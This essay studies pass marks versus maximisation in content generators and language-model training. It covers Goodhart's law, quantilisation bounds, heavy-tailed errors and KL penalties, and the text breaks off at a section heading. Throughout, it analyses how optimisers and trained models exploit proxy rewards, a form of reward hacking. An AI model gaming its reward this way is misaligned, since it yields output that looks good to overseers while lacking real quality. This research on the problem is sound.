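# Using quality measures as pass marks instead of quantities to maximise

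## Passing a test and maximising a score

Programs can generate stories, puzzles, game levels and even the rules of new games. Nearly all of them need a number that stands for quality so that they can select among outputs. Usually they maximise that number, but it can instead serve as a pass mark. Any candidate that reaches a fixed value is then acceptable, a higher score gives no advantage, and a separate rule, often a preference for variety, determines which acceptable candidates to keep. This approach attracts interest because outputs with extremely high scores are often bad. Whether a pass mark solves this problem or only moves it elsewhere depends on design details that are easy to confuse.

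### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A *proxy* is a computable measure that stands in for the quality people actually care about. For example, the number of moves in a puzzle's solution can be a proxy for how interesting the puzzle is. In some fields the true quality can be measured, though at some expense, as when an engineer loads a model bridge until it breaks. Creative work has no such measurement. Togelius, Khalifa and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionary Machine Learning and Games*, explain that judging a game level is hard and often requires playing it, and that writing code to judge it is often harder still. Many designers therefore use proxies, either having a simulated player attempt the level or training a model to predict its quality. Some ask a human player to score each candidate, which is closer to measuring the true quality, but this is slow and players' tastes differ. Khalifa,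 Gallotta and colleagues (2025), in *The Procedural Content Generation Benchmark*, collected twelve generation problems so that researchers could compare methods on the same tasks. Even there, a search algorithm rather than a person tests whether a *Super Mario Bros.* level is playable.

Charles Goodhart, a British economist, observed in a 1975 article on monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers rely on it for control. Goodhart's law is better known in the wording "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The same problem can arise when a level generator maximises a proxy for quality. Longer solutions may go with better puzzles among levels that people have designed, but a search program is not limited to such levels and will find others whose solutions are long for reasons unrelated to quality. *Proxy exploitation* means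 raising the proxy in ways that do not raise, or that lower, the true quality, and it can happen through blind trial and error without any intent.

Pass marks are also subject to Goodhart's law. One measure of English schools has been the number of GCSE examinations passed at grade C. Schools responded by concentrating on pupils at the border between a D and a C, where effort could turn a fail into a pass, rather than on helping pupils reach the top grade.

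### Satisficing

The idea of settling for good enough is older than Goodhart's law. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the American economist Herbert Simon objected to the standard assumption that decision-makers rank every possible outcome and pick the best. He saw no evidence that people do this in choices of any complexity. In his simplified model, the pay-off is 1 for a satisfactory outcome and 0 for an unsatisfactory one, and the boundary between them is called the *aspiration level*. He gives the example of a house seller who regards $15,000 as acceptable and anything above it as satisfactory. Simon anticipated the objection that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000. He replied that offers may arrive one at a time, so that the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next, and that the two-valued pay-off may be close enough to the real one when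 extra money adds little satisfaction.

Much of what later designs do already appears in that paper. When several things matter, such as a job's salary, climate and prestige, Simon set a minimum for each and called an option satisfactory if it met them all, so the chooser doesn't have to put a dollar value on prestige. When options come up in sequence, the chooser takes the first satisfactory one. The aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. In a second paper, published in 1956, Simon named this behaviour *satisficing*, a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice".

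His reason for it was economy. People have limited information and can compute only so much, and a search for a merely good option is far cheaper than a search for the best. From two chess positions Simon estimated that it cut some 10²⁴ possible sequences of sixteen moves to fewer than a hundred lines worth examining. But nothing is wrong with the measure in the house sale. More money is better, and a seller who stops at $16,000 may lose something real. A level generator is in nearly the opposite position: its computer can often reach very high scores cheaply, and the worry is that they are not worth having. So the case for thresholds as a defence against proxy exploitation needs an argument of its own, which Simon's papers do not supply. (An informal essay, *Principled Satisficing To Avoid Goodhart*, joins the two ideas, but without any mathematics.)

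### A maze scored by the length of its solution

A maze generator might fill a ten-by-ten grid with floor and wall tiles. The maze's score is the number of steps between the two floor tiles furthest apart, measured along the shortest route. This score seems sensible, because a maze should take more than a few steps to cross. The highest possible score on this grid is 54, according to *PCGRL* (Khalifa, Bontrager and colleagues, 2020), which describes level generators trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error with a numerical reward.

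A map with a path length of 54 is easy to draw. Every tile in the first, third, fifth, seventh and ninth rows is open, a single tile joins each of these rows to the next, at alternate ends, and one more tile in the tenth row extends the end of the route. This gives 55 floor tiles and a path of 54 steps. The map is one folded corridor with no junctions, so a player who enters at one end has no choices to make before reaching the other. Khalifa and colleagues warn that a generator trained towards a path length of 54 will learn to make only maps with that path length. They give this as a reason for their own design but did not run the experiment.

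Other proxies for difficulty fail in much the same way. Sokoban is a Japanese puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto goal squares, and one measure of a Sokoban level counts the straight runs of pushes in its solution. Placing a row of boxes right next to a row of goals raises that count by one per box, for as many boxes as will fit, but makes the level more tedious but no harder. Jarušek and Pelánek studied hundreds of hours of people working on more than 100 problems in Sokoban and two other puzzles, and found large differences in difficulty that solution length, another proxy, does not easily capture.

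The same measure can also be used as a test. The 2025 benchmark by Khalifa and colleagues gives the example of a maze that must take at least 20 steps to solve. A vast number of ten-by-ten mazes pass, many of them with forks and dead ends, and none of them gains anything from a longer solution. The folded corridor has lost its advantage but still passes, so the result depends heavily on which of the passing mazes the designer keeps.

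### Three decisions in every design

A designer who uses pass marks has to decide what to test, where to set the mark, and how to choose among the candidates that pass.

A test usually checks something narrower than its name suggests. In practice, "solvable" means that a particular program found a solution within a given limit on computation. In Khalifa and colleagues' 2020 experiments, the Sokoban solver stopped after about 5,000 positions and could handle only simple levels. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a Sokoban generator that also discards any level its solver cannot finish under a cap. Some of the discarded levels are presumably good, hard ones. Solvability is also far from a guarantee of quality. *Automatic puzzle level generation* (2015) reports that a 1996 Sokoban generator yielded only 14 good levels in every 500, even though it checked for playability.

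Where to set the pass mark depends partly on what the generator can reach. In the benchmark by Khalifa and colleagues, none of the three search methods they tried produced a *Super Mario Bros.* level that met all the requirements after 200 generations. A mark that nearly every output meets filters out almost nothing. Raising the mark gradually turns the test into maximisation. For example, if the ten-by-ten maze must have 54 steps, only the maximiser's maps pass.

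The simplest way to choose among passing candidates is by chance. The designer can keep the first one that passes, as Simon's house seller does, or draw one at random, as in quantilisation, which samples from a top fraction of the candidates instead of taking the best. Creative systems more often use a *diversity measure*, which computes how much a candidate differs from the others. Novelty search, an evolutionary method, selects for difference itself, and DivPO, a method of training language models, favours the most unusual of the passing responses. The designer can also use a second quality score or have a person choose.

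A search left to choose among passing outputs can settle on ones that are nearly the same. Khalifa and colleagues ran an evolution strategy, which repeatedly alters its best candidates and keeps the best of the results, on a maze problem with the quality test as its only aim. Every run ended with all 100 mazes passing, but few if any of them differed enough from the rest to count as unique. This is close to *collapse*, in which a generator produces one or a few outputs over and over.

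Diversity measures are also proxies, though, and can be exploited in the same way. Khalifa and colleagues suggest, as an example, that two mazes count as fully different when their solutions differ in at least five actions. Flipping the folded corridor from left to right changes the direction of 45 of its 54 steps, so the two corridors count as fully different even though a player would find the second just as dull as the first.

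### Gates, average constraints and capped scores

People use the word "threshold" for several rules that behave differently. Here, *p*(*x*) is the proxy score of a candidate *x*, and *t* is the threshold.

- A *gate* tests each candidate separately: *x* passes if *p*(*x*) ≥ *t* and fails otherwise. The candidates that satisfy every requirement form the *feasible set*.
- An *average constraint* applies to the system's mean score. The average of *p*(*x*) over its outputs must reach *t*, and single outputs may fall short.
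- A *capped score* is min(*p*(*x*), *t*). It climbs like an ordinary score up to the threshold and is flat beyond it.

Suppose that, on a larger grid, a generator makes four mazes with solutions of 6, 6, 6 and 62 steps, and that *t* is 20. Only the last maze passes a gate. The four together satisfy an average constraint because their mean is exactly 20, although three of them are trivial. The 42 surplus steps in the long maze make up for the 14 that each of the others lacks. Under a cap, the scores become 6, 6, 6 and 20, with a mean of 9.5, so the surplus adds nothing to the score. An average constraint can therefore reward extreme outputs, while a gate or a cap gives no extra credit for exceeding *t*.

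Below the threshold, a capped score still works like any score to be maximised. Search methods often need this, because a test that nearly everything fails doesn't show which candidates are closer to passing. In the benchmark of Khalifa and colleagues, the quality value runs from 0 to 1 according to how close a level is to passing, and reaches 1 when the level passes. One of their fitness functions (fitness is the score by which an evolutionary algorithm selects) then adds further aims one at a time. With *q* for quality, *c* for how well the level matches a designer's request and *d* for its difference from the rest of the population, the fitness is *q*/3 until *q* reaches 1, then (1 + *c*)/3 until *c* reaches 1, and then (2 + *d*)/3, so diversity can't make up for a failed quality test.

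### Filtering a generator and training one

In *filtering*, the designer leaves the generator unchanged and discards whatever fails. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* filters its Sokoban levels. A program samples positions for the floor, player, boxes and targets, a solver searches for a solution, and the program replaces any level for which the solver finds none. The thousandth candidate comes from the same distribution as the first, so exploits get through only as often as the generator produces them by chance.

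In *training to pass*, the verdict feeds back into the generator, so whatever passed becomes more frequent. Khalifa and colleagues trained agents this way. Each agent altered a random level a little at a time, was rewarded for changes that brought the level closer to the goal, and stopped on reaching it. If a trick passes reliably and is easy to learn, training can increase its frequency from one candidate in a thousand to nearly all of them. Khalifa and colleagues had a related worry that an agent free to alter everything would ignore the starting level and converge on a single optimal solution, so during training they let it change at most 20% of the tiles.

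Evolutionary search falls between the two. It usually produces levels rather than a trained generator, but its candidates descend from earlier ones that scored well, so the effect of selecting for high scores accumulates over generations. Both search and reinforcement learning need someone to write the proxy. *Representing and Generating Levels Over Time through Playtrace Reconstructive Partitioning* (2026) describes search as guided by a human-written fitness function and reinforcement learning by a human-written reward. *PCGRLLM* (2025) notes that the quality and diversity of the levels depend largely on that reward.

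### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can establish how a threshold affects selection, given assumptions about how the proxy relates to true quality, but those assumptions may not hold for stories or puzzles. The closest thing to a direct test is an experiment with a *gold evaluator*. An evaluator is any program, model or person that scores candidates, and a gold evaluator is a trusted one that stands for true quality and is hidden from the system being optimised. If the system exploits the proxy, the proxy score rises while the gold score falls. The weakness of this test is that the gold evaluator is often only another model.

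Evolutionary and reinforcement-learning experiments with games show what a search finds under a given rule. Readers can inspect the resulting levels, but the experiments seldom include a numerical measure of the levels' true quality. Studies of language-model training have the same gap. Their proxy is commonly a *reward model*, which researchers train on human preferences to score each response. Records of training runs show which exploits occurred, but usually there is no matching run under a different rule for comparison. Human judgement of the finished work is the most direct evidence of quality, although the samples tend to be small and the judges disagree.

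Many studies compare two methods at equal proxy score and report that one gives more varied output. This is good evidence that the added variety did not lower the proxy score, but no evidence that exploitation fell, because the proxy itself is in doubt. A hundred different ways of cheating a test would produce the same results as a hundred good puzzles. Khalifa and colleagues, whose benchmark counts the levels that pass and the levels that are unique, claim only that a generator that solves one of their problems is good for the "hypothetical player" whom the evaluation functions describe. To find out whether exploitation fell, a study needs a judgement of quality that was not used to select the output.

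## What a pass mark does to selection, in theory

A mathematical model can treat true quality as a known number, which hardly any experiment on stories or game levels can do. In the usual model, a candidate's proxy score is *p* = *v* + *e*, where *v* is the true quality and *e* is the error, meaning everything that raises or lowers the score without making the candidate better or worse. An unchanging generator produces candidates at random, with probabilities given by the *base distribution*. A maximiser draws *n* candidates and keeps the one with the highest *p*. A designer with a gate can draw until a candidate reaches the threshold *t* and keep that one, which amounts to choosing at random among everything that passes.

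### When the error is only noise

Suppose that quality and error are independent and that each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A candidate of quality 1 is one standard deviation better than the generator's average. Quality and error vary equally, so on average half of any score is quality and half is error. The best of 100 candidates scores 3.55 on average and has an expected quality of about 1.77. A random draw from the top 10% scores 2.48 on average and has an expected quality of about 1.24. The pass mark therefore yields 30% less expected quality than maximising, and its only advantage is that the search takes about 10 candidates instead of 100.

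The maximiser's winner does fall short of its score, by 1.77 on average. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of intelligent agents, calls this regressional Goodhart and places it first among four forms of Goodhart's law that tend to appear as optimisation gets stronger. The shortfall is no reason to prefer a lower-scoring candidate, because the top scorer still has the highest expected quality.

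In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) proved a result for the case where quality and error are normally distributed and quality varies more than error. As the pass mark becomes very high, the expected quality of the passing candidates grows in proportion to it, while the correlation between score and quality among those candidates shrinks to zero. They call this combination benign. A designer who finds no correlation between score and quality among the passing candidates therefore can't conclude from that alone that the measure is being exploited.

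### When a few candidates are exploits

Now suppose 1% of the candidates are exploits, worthless outputs that outscore every genuine one. The best of 100 random candidates is an exploit if the sample contains at least one, which has a probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The top 10% of candidates consists of the exploits and the highest-scoring genuine candidates, which make up 1% and 9% of all candidates respectively, so a random draw from it is an exploit one time in ten. The top 1% consists entirely of exploits, so a random draw from it is always an exploit.

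The table combines this case with the normal model. It assumes that an exploit has a quality of −3, three standard deviations below the average genuine candidate.

| Rule | Expected quality without exploits | Chance of picking an exploit | Expected quality with exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw from top 50% | 0.56 | 2% | 0.50 |
| Random draw from top 20% | 0.99 | 5% | 0.81 |
| Random draw from top 10% | 1.24 | 10% | 0.85 |
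| Random draw from top 5% | 1.46 | 20% | 0.62 |
| Random draw from top 1% | 1.88 | 100% | −3.00 |
| Best of 100 | 1.77 | 63% | −1.25 |

A pass mark that is too lax gives up quality, and one strict enough to exclude nearly every genuine candidate does worse than maximising. Generating more candidates makes maximising more likely to select an exploit. The best of 1,000 candidates is an exploit more than 99.9% of the time, while a draw from the top 10% is an exploit one time in ten, regardless of how many candidates there are.

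The best pass mark depends on how common exploits are, which the designer usually doesn't know. If only one candidate in 10,000 were an exploit, maximising would be the better rule, because the best of 100 would have an expected quality of 1.73, against 1.24 for the top 10%.

The result of using a pass mark also depends on how many genuine candidates can pass. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes a small grid world in which one tile displays a reward of 1 but is truly worth 0, and one, two or four goal tiles display 0.9 and are truly worth 0.9. An agent that stays wherever the displayed reward is highest earns a true reward of 0. If it picked at random among tiles displaying at least 0.9, it would earn an average of 0.45 with one goal tile, 0.6 with two and 0.72 with four.

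### The quantiliser bound

In these examples, the chance of an exploit never exceeds its base rate divided by the fraction that passes. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proved a general version of this bound in a 2016 workshop paper. Her rule, *quantilisation*, sorts candidates by proxy score and draws at random from the top fraction *q* of the base distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarises the work, describes quantilisation as a formal version of satisficing. If the generator doesn't change, quantilisation is equivalent to a gate followed by a random draw, since every threshold *t* lets through some fraction *q*.

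The proof is short. Let γ(*x*) be the probability that the generator produces candidate *x*, and let *c*(*x*) be the harm that *x* does, which may be zero but not negative. The quantiliser gives probability 0 to everything below the mark. The remaining probabilities add up to *q*, so it divides each of them by *q* to make them add up to 1. (If several candidates tie at the mark, it may take only part of their probability.) No candidate's probability therefore exceeds γ(*x*)/*q*. Multiplying by *c*(*x*) and adding up over all candidates gives

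expected harm under the quantiliser ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm under the base distribution.

Drawing from the top 10% multiplies expected harm by at most 10, and drawing from the top 1% by at most 100. The exploit example reaches both limits.

The proof holds however wrong the proxy score is, and the designer needn't know which candidates are harmful. *Embedded Agency* gives this as the main appeal of the idea, since one can trust a class of actions without trusting any single action in it. Taylor also showed that no other rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher average proxy score. To meet the guarantee for every possible harm, a rule must give each candidate at most 1/*q* times its base probability. A quantiliser gets the highest average score within that limit by giving the top-scoring candidates their maximum probability, in order, until the probabilities add up to 1.

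Maximising over a limited sample has a bound of the same kind. A candidate has *n* chances to appear among *n* draws, so picking the best of *n* multiplies expected harm by at most *n*, compared with a single draw. Picking the best of 100 therefore has the same bound as drawing at random from the top 1%. Mild selection protects the designer, and a pass mark is one way to keep selection mild.

### What the bound requires

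The base distribution must already be fairly safe. If 30% of a generator's levels are broken, a tenfold limit on harm rules out nothing. MIRI warns in its summary that the results depend strongly on the choice of this distribution, and that quantilisers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* formalises this requirement as an unknown, non-negative harm whose average under the base distribution stays below a fixed limit.

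The bound also applies to one choice at a time, but many generators build a level in steps. Suppose an exploit needs ten particular steps in a row, and at each point the base generator picks the needed step 10% of the time and that step scores highest. The base generator completes the exploit once in ten billion attempts. A gate that accepts the top 10% of finished levels could raise this to once in a billion, while a gate that accepts only the top 10% at every step produces the exploit every time. Taylor found that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to Markov decision processes, the standard model of step-by-step decisions, with an algorithm that finds the right behaviour in polynomial time, so computation is not the main obstacle.

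The random draw is the most awkward requirement for the designs relevant to creative systems. Suppose a designer collects ten passing candidates and keeps the one that differs most from the rest. Each candidate now has ten chances to be drawn, so the limit on harm rises from 10 times the base rate to 100 times, the same as for the best of 100. Exploits may well look unusual. If they always do, the designer keeps one whenever the ten include one, which happens 65% of the time in the running example. Choosing for diversity can therefore undo the pass mark's protection, but it need not, because exploits that closely resemble one another would lose out to varied genuine work.

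### Errors with heavy tails

Real errors vary in size, and the extreme ones matter most when the pass mark is high. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the probability of large values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied how the true quality of passing candidates changes as the pass mark rises without limit. They note that their model could describe a satisficing agent that takes random acceptable actions.

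Their answer depends on the tail of the error, provided that error and quality are independent. If the tail is sufficiently light and quality has no upper limit, expected quality rises without limit as the pass mark rises. If the error has a heavy tail and quality has a sufficiently lighter one, expected quality falls back to the average of the base distribution, the same as with no selection. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. It happens because a very large sum of two heavy-tailed quantities usually comes from one extreme value rather than two fairly large ones. When only the error has a heavy tail, the extreme value is nearly always the error, and the quality is ordinary.

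The decline can start before the pass mark is absurdly high, as the following example shows. Quality is still standard normal, but the error follows a Student *t*-distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose chance of exceeding a large value *x* shrinks only as 1/*x*³. The expected quality of the passing candidates equals the density of proxy scores at the mark divided by the fraction that pass.

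| Pass mark *t* | Fraction that pass | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.51 |
| 2 | 11% | 0.91 |
| 4 | 2% | 0.77 |
| 10 | about 1 in 900 | 0.30 |
| 100 | about 1 in a million | 0.03 |

A designer who raised the pass mark from 2 to 10 would reject 99% of the candidates that used to pass and be left with a worse selection.

Kwa and colleagues mainly examined a different safeguard, the penalty for KL divergence that developers often add when they train language models on a reward model. KL divergence is an average measure of how far the trained model's outputs have moved from those of the original. The penalty fails when the reward is heavy-tailed, because for any average reward, however high, and any KL divergence, however small, some model achieves both. This model behaves like the original nearly all the time but raises the probability of rewards above some level *t* to *c*/*t*,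 where *c* is a constant. Those rare outputs add at least about *c* to the average reward, while the KL divergence approaches zero as *t* grows.

A pass/fail reward closes this route. Every passing output earns 1 regardless of its score, so an exploit that appears once in a thousand outputs can add at most 0.001 to the average reward. An average constraint leaves the route open, as in the example of the four mazes. Kwa and colleagues accept that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but they point out a drawback when true value has a heavy tail. For example, clipped rewards would give a stock-trading agent no incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses.

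Taylor's bound and a limit on KL divergence differ most in how tightly they restrict rare exploits. Suppose the base generator produces some exploit once in a million draws. Under Taylor's bound, a quantiliser that draws from the top 10% produces it at most once in 100,000. The quantiliser's KL divergence from the base generator is about 2.3 nats, but a different model within the same limit could produce the exploit about 20% of the time.

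This suggests a measure of distance that is more sensitive to large increases in probability. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable order α. It proves that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, a limit on Rényi divergence of any order above 1 also limits the average proxy reward. The best possible model under such a limit gives probability 0 to outputs whose score *p* is below a threshold *t*, and multiplies the base probability of every other output by a factor proportional to (*p* − *t*)^(1/(α − 1)). As α grows, the exponent approaches zero and the factor becomes the same for all passing outputs, which turns the rule into a quantiliser. The possible rules therefore range from exponential weighting by score, which is the KL solution,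 to a gate with a random draw.

Zhang and colleagues' theorems concern the proxy reward, and quality can still be poor when the proxy reward is moderate. In training experiments with rewards that they had deliberately given heavy tails, the proxy tracked a gold evaluator more closely under higher orders of Rényi divergence than under KL divergence. However, the gold evaluator was only a second, stronger reward model.

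### Errors that depend on quality

Heavy tails may not be the usual problem. Kwa and colleagues used two open reward models to score 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 sequences written by a language model. The scores were mostly consistent with light tails, though one set on random text was ambiguous. Optimisation should be safe if error is light-tailed and independent of quality, yet Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that optimising too hard against small reward models lowers true quality. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality are not independent. The features that give a response a very large error may be ones that people dislike.

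Kwa and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a proxy whose errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Quality is standard normal. Candidates within one standard deviation of the average get a normal error with variance 4, and all others get an exact score. A very high score then almost always belongs to a middling candidate with a large positive error. Kwa and colleagues say that expected quality approaches 0 as the mark rises. A direct calculation gives 1, because candidates at the upper edge of the middling group need the smallest errors to pass. Their point still holds, since raising the mark beyond a certain level stops improving quality.

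When the error depends on quality, passing candidates can also be worse than average. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed a case in which quality averages 1 and cannot fall below 0, and the error tends to be largest where quality is lowest. In one version, about one candidate in 400 reaches a pass mark of 20, and those that do have an average quality of about 0.0025. If the error has a lighter tail, average quality falls faster as the pass mark rises, the opposite of what the independent case would suggest. The earlier *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) similarly reports a negative correlation between score and quality among the top scorers when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than quality has.

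These constructions are artificial, but the row of boxes beside a row of goals in Sokoban follows the same pattern, because one change both produces the error and lowers the quality. A lenient mark is safer than a strict one where a proxy has weaknesses of this kind. If a third of the base generator's candidates reach the mark, selection can at most triple the expected harm, whatever form the error takes.

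### Training moves the base distribution

All of this assumes that the generator doesn't change. Training it to pass breaks that assumption, and the guarantee then quickly loses its value, as the running example shows. Exploits make up 1% of candidates and always pass a gate set at the top 10%, while genuine candidates pass one time in eleven. Suppose that each round of training changes how often the generator attempts exploits and genuine puzzles in proportion to their pass rates, without making the genuine attempts any better. The odds of an exploit then rise elevenfold per round. The share of exploits goes from 1% to 10% after one round, which is also what filtering gives, and then to 55%, 93% and 99%, even though the pass mark stays fixed and exceeding it earns no extra reward.

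Taylor's theorem still applies in every round, but it only limits harm relative to the current generator. Once that generator produces exploits 55% of the time, a limit of ten times its harm is useless. By the fourth round, harm is 99 times that of the original generator, whereas filtering kept it to at most ten times. The same mechanism can also make a generator collapse onto whichever trick passes most reliably, as happened with chess puzzle generators trained on pass/fail rewards. Evolutionary search carries a similar risk.

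The pace depends on what training changes. If the generator also learns to make genuine puzzles that pass, the exploit's advantage shrinks, and it disappears once both pass equally often. If the generator learned to reproduce the passing candidates in exactly the proportions in which they passed, exploits would stay at 10% of its output, because filtering again at the same mark would remove nothing. A relative mark is worse. If each round keeps the top 10% of the current generator's output, exploits make up all of that 10% in the second round, and the limit on harm grows from 10 to 100 to 1,000 times the original level.

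One remedy is to compare every trained generator with the original and limit how much more likely any output can become. A KL penalty limits this only on average, so it can miss rare exploits, as the 20% figure shows. Capping the increase at a factor of 1/*q* for every output would restore Taylor's bound, but the training procedure would have to enforce the cap on outputs that nobody has yet seen. A writer for the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, called training a quantiliser an open problem in a reply to readers. Filtering avoids this problem by leaving the generator unchanged, but it requires about 1/*q* candidates for each one kept.

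## Constraints, weighted penalties and what gets optimised next

A designer who trains a generator on a proxy usually also wants it to stay close to the original model. The designer can use a weighted penalty, which maximises the average score minus some multiple of the KL divergence from the original, or a constraint, which keeps the model as close to the original as possible provided that the average score reaches *t*. In the simplest setting the two methods have the same solution, even though the constraint sounds like a pass mark and the penalty like maximisation.

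### The weight that turns a constraint into a penalty

The link between the two is the *Lagrange multiplier*, a number λ that works as the price of a requirement. Here the price is in KL divergence: if λ is 2, raising the required average by 0.01 costs about 0.02 nats of extra divergence. At the right price, the designer can drop the constraint and minimise a single quantity,

KL divergence + λ × (*t* − average score),

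and the minimum falls where the average score is exactly *t*. If the original model already meets the requirement, the requirement costs nothing and λ is 0.

The solution takes a few lines. Let γ(*x*) be the probability of candidate *x* under the original model, as before, and π(*x*) its probability under the new one. Adding a little probability to *x* changes the combined quantity at the rate ln(π(*x*)/γ(*x*)) + 1 − λ*p*(*x*). At the minimum this rate is the same for every candidate, because otherwise moving some probability from a candidate with a high rate to one with a low rate would reduce the total. So ln(π(*x*)/γ(*x*)) − λ*p*(*x*) is the same number for every candidate, which means

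π(*x*) = γ(*x*) × exp(λ*p*(*x*)) / *Z*,

where *Z* is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, derive this formula and note that penalised reward maximisation, the standard way to train language models on human preferences, gives the same one. The reason is that *t* is fixed, so minimising the combined quantity is the same as maximising

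average score − (1/λ) × KL divergence,

which is the penalised objective with a penalty weight β of 1/λ. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates a proof that needs no calculus: the penalised objective equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence from the distribution above, so nothing else can do as well.

An average constraint therefore favours high scores exponentially. If two candidates start out equally likely and one scores a point higher, it ends up e^λ times as likely, even when both are far above *t*. Dropping the penalty is worse, because plain reward maximisation then puts all the probability on the top-scoring output, or on several if they tie (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022, *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*). This would happen even if the score captured human preferences perfectly, so collapse is a separate problem from proxy exploitation.

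### Three responses

Suppose the original model gives three responses with equal probability, and they score 1, 0.5 and 0. Its average score is 0.5. The table compares some ways of raising the average.

| Rule | Response scoring 1 | Response scoring 0.5 | Response scoring 0 | Average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Average of at least 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
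| Average of at least 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| Gate at 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Maximise with no penalty | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.10 |

For an average of 0.75, λ is about 1.67, so a penalty weight of about 0.6 gives the same row. The gate reaches the same average by removing the response that scores 0 and leaving the other two equally likely, but its divergence is twice as large. The average constraint keeps the failing response 12% of the time and offsets this by favouring the top scorer. Raising the required average to 0.9 still does not remove the failing response, and it increases the top scorer's share of the output to 83%.

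The equivalence holds only at matching values of λ and β, and these depend on the scores. Suppose the top response turns out to be an exploit that scores 10 instead of 1. The gate's probabilities stay the same. With the penalty weight still at 0.6, the exploit makes up all but about one in five million outputs. Under the average constraint, the original model now averages 3.5, well above the required 0.75, so λ falls to 0 and the exploit and the failing response each stay at one third. The constraint does less damage than the fixed penalty, but it no longer improves the model, because one inflated score offsets the others in the average.

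### A gate as an average constraint on pass/fail scores

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, treat both kinds of requirement with one theorem. (This Khalifa is not the author of the level-generation papers.) Their example asks for text that is always about sports and mentions a female character half the time. Each requirement sets the average of a feature that is either 1 or 0. The average must be 1 for sports and 0.5 for the female character. An average of 1 is possible only if every output has the feature, so the sports requirement is effectively a gate.

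By the theorem, exactly one of the distributions that meet such requirements is closest to the original model. When every requirement is a gate, this distribution is the original model with the failing outputs removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up. When the requirements are averages, it has the exponential form derived above. If the original distribution is uniform, staying close to it means maximising entropy, as in the maximum entropy principle that the physicist E. T. Jaynes set out in 1957.

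So the exponential preference for high scores does no harm if the score can only be 1 or 0. In the three-response example, a pass mark of 0.5 turns the scores into 1, 1 and 0. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the failing response then appears about once in 44,000 outputs, and the other two remain equally likely. More generally, *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) proves that with a pass/fail reward, the ideal solution of the penalised problem approaches the gated distribution as the penalty weight goes to zero.

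They also argue that training often misses this ideal. The smaller the penalty weight, the more the pass rate dominates each training step, and the pass rate is the same whether a model spreads its probability over all the passing answers or puts it all on one. In the example, moving from an even split to a single passing response adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the KL divergence. This lowers the reward by 0.07 at a penalty weight of 0.1, and by only 0.007 at 0.01. A weight small enough to remove nearly all failures therefore does little to preserve variety. For this reason, Korbak and colleagues recommend separating the question of which distribution the designer wants from the question of how well the training method approximates it.

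### When no penalty weight will do

The equivalence depends on convexity. A problem is convex if a mixture of two solutions always scores at least as well as the average of their scores. Choosing a probability for every possible output is a convex problem, because a mixture of two distributions is also a distribution. Choosing a single puzzle or the internal weights of a neural network is not a convex problem.

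Suppose a designer has three puzzles. Puzzle A scores 1 for novelty and 0 for quality, puzzle B scores 0.4 for both, and puzzle C scores 0 for novelty and 1 for quality. The designer wants the most novel puzzle with a quality of at least 0.4, which is B. No weighted sum of novelty and quality selects B. If *c* is the weight on quality, the totals are 1 for A, 0.4 + 0.4*c* for B and *c* for C, so B beats A only if *c* is above 1.5 and beats C only if *c* is below 0.67. Requiring only an average quality of 0.4 doesn't select B either. Using A 60% of the time and C 40% of the time meets that requirement and gives a higher average novelty, 0.6, but 60% of the puzzles used then score 0 for quality.

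Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give the continuous example of minimising cos(*x*) for *x* between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin(*x*) at or below some limit between 0 and 1. The constrained solution is the point where sin(*x*) equals the limit. The weighted sum cos(*x*) + *c* sin(*x*) is smallest at one of the two ends of the range whatever *c* is, so every weight either breaks the limit or leaves cos(*x*) at its maximum. They conclude that fixed weights are the wrong default for non-negotiable requirements.

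Another kind of penalty applies only when a model falls short of a requirement. *Constrained Deep Networks* (2019) describes a common version, the square of the shortfall. Once the model meets the requirement, the penalty and its gradient, which guides training, are both zero. Scoring above the threshold then brings no further benefit, as with the capped score. The gradient also shrinks as the shortfall does, so if a lower score would improve another part of the objective, the model will usually end up slightly below the threshold.

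### A target in known units

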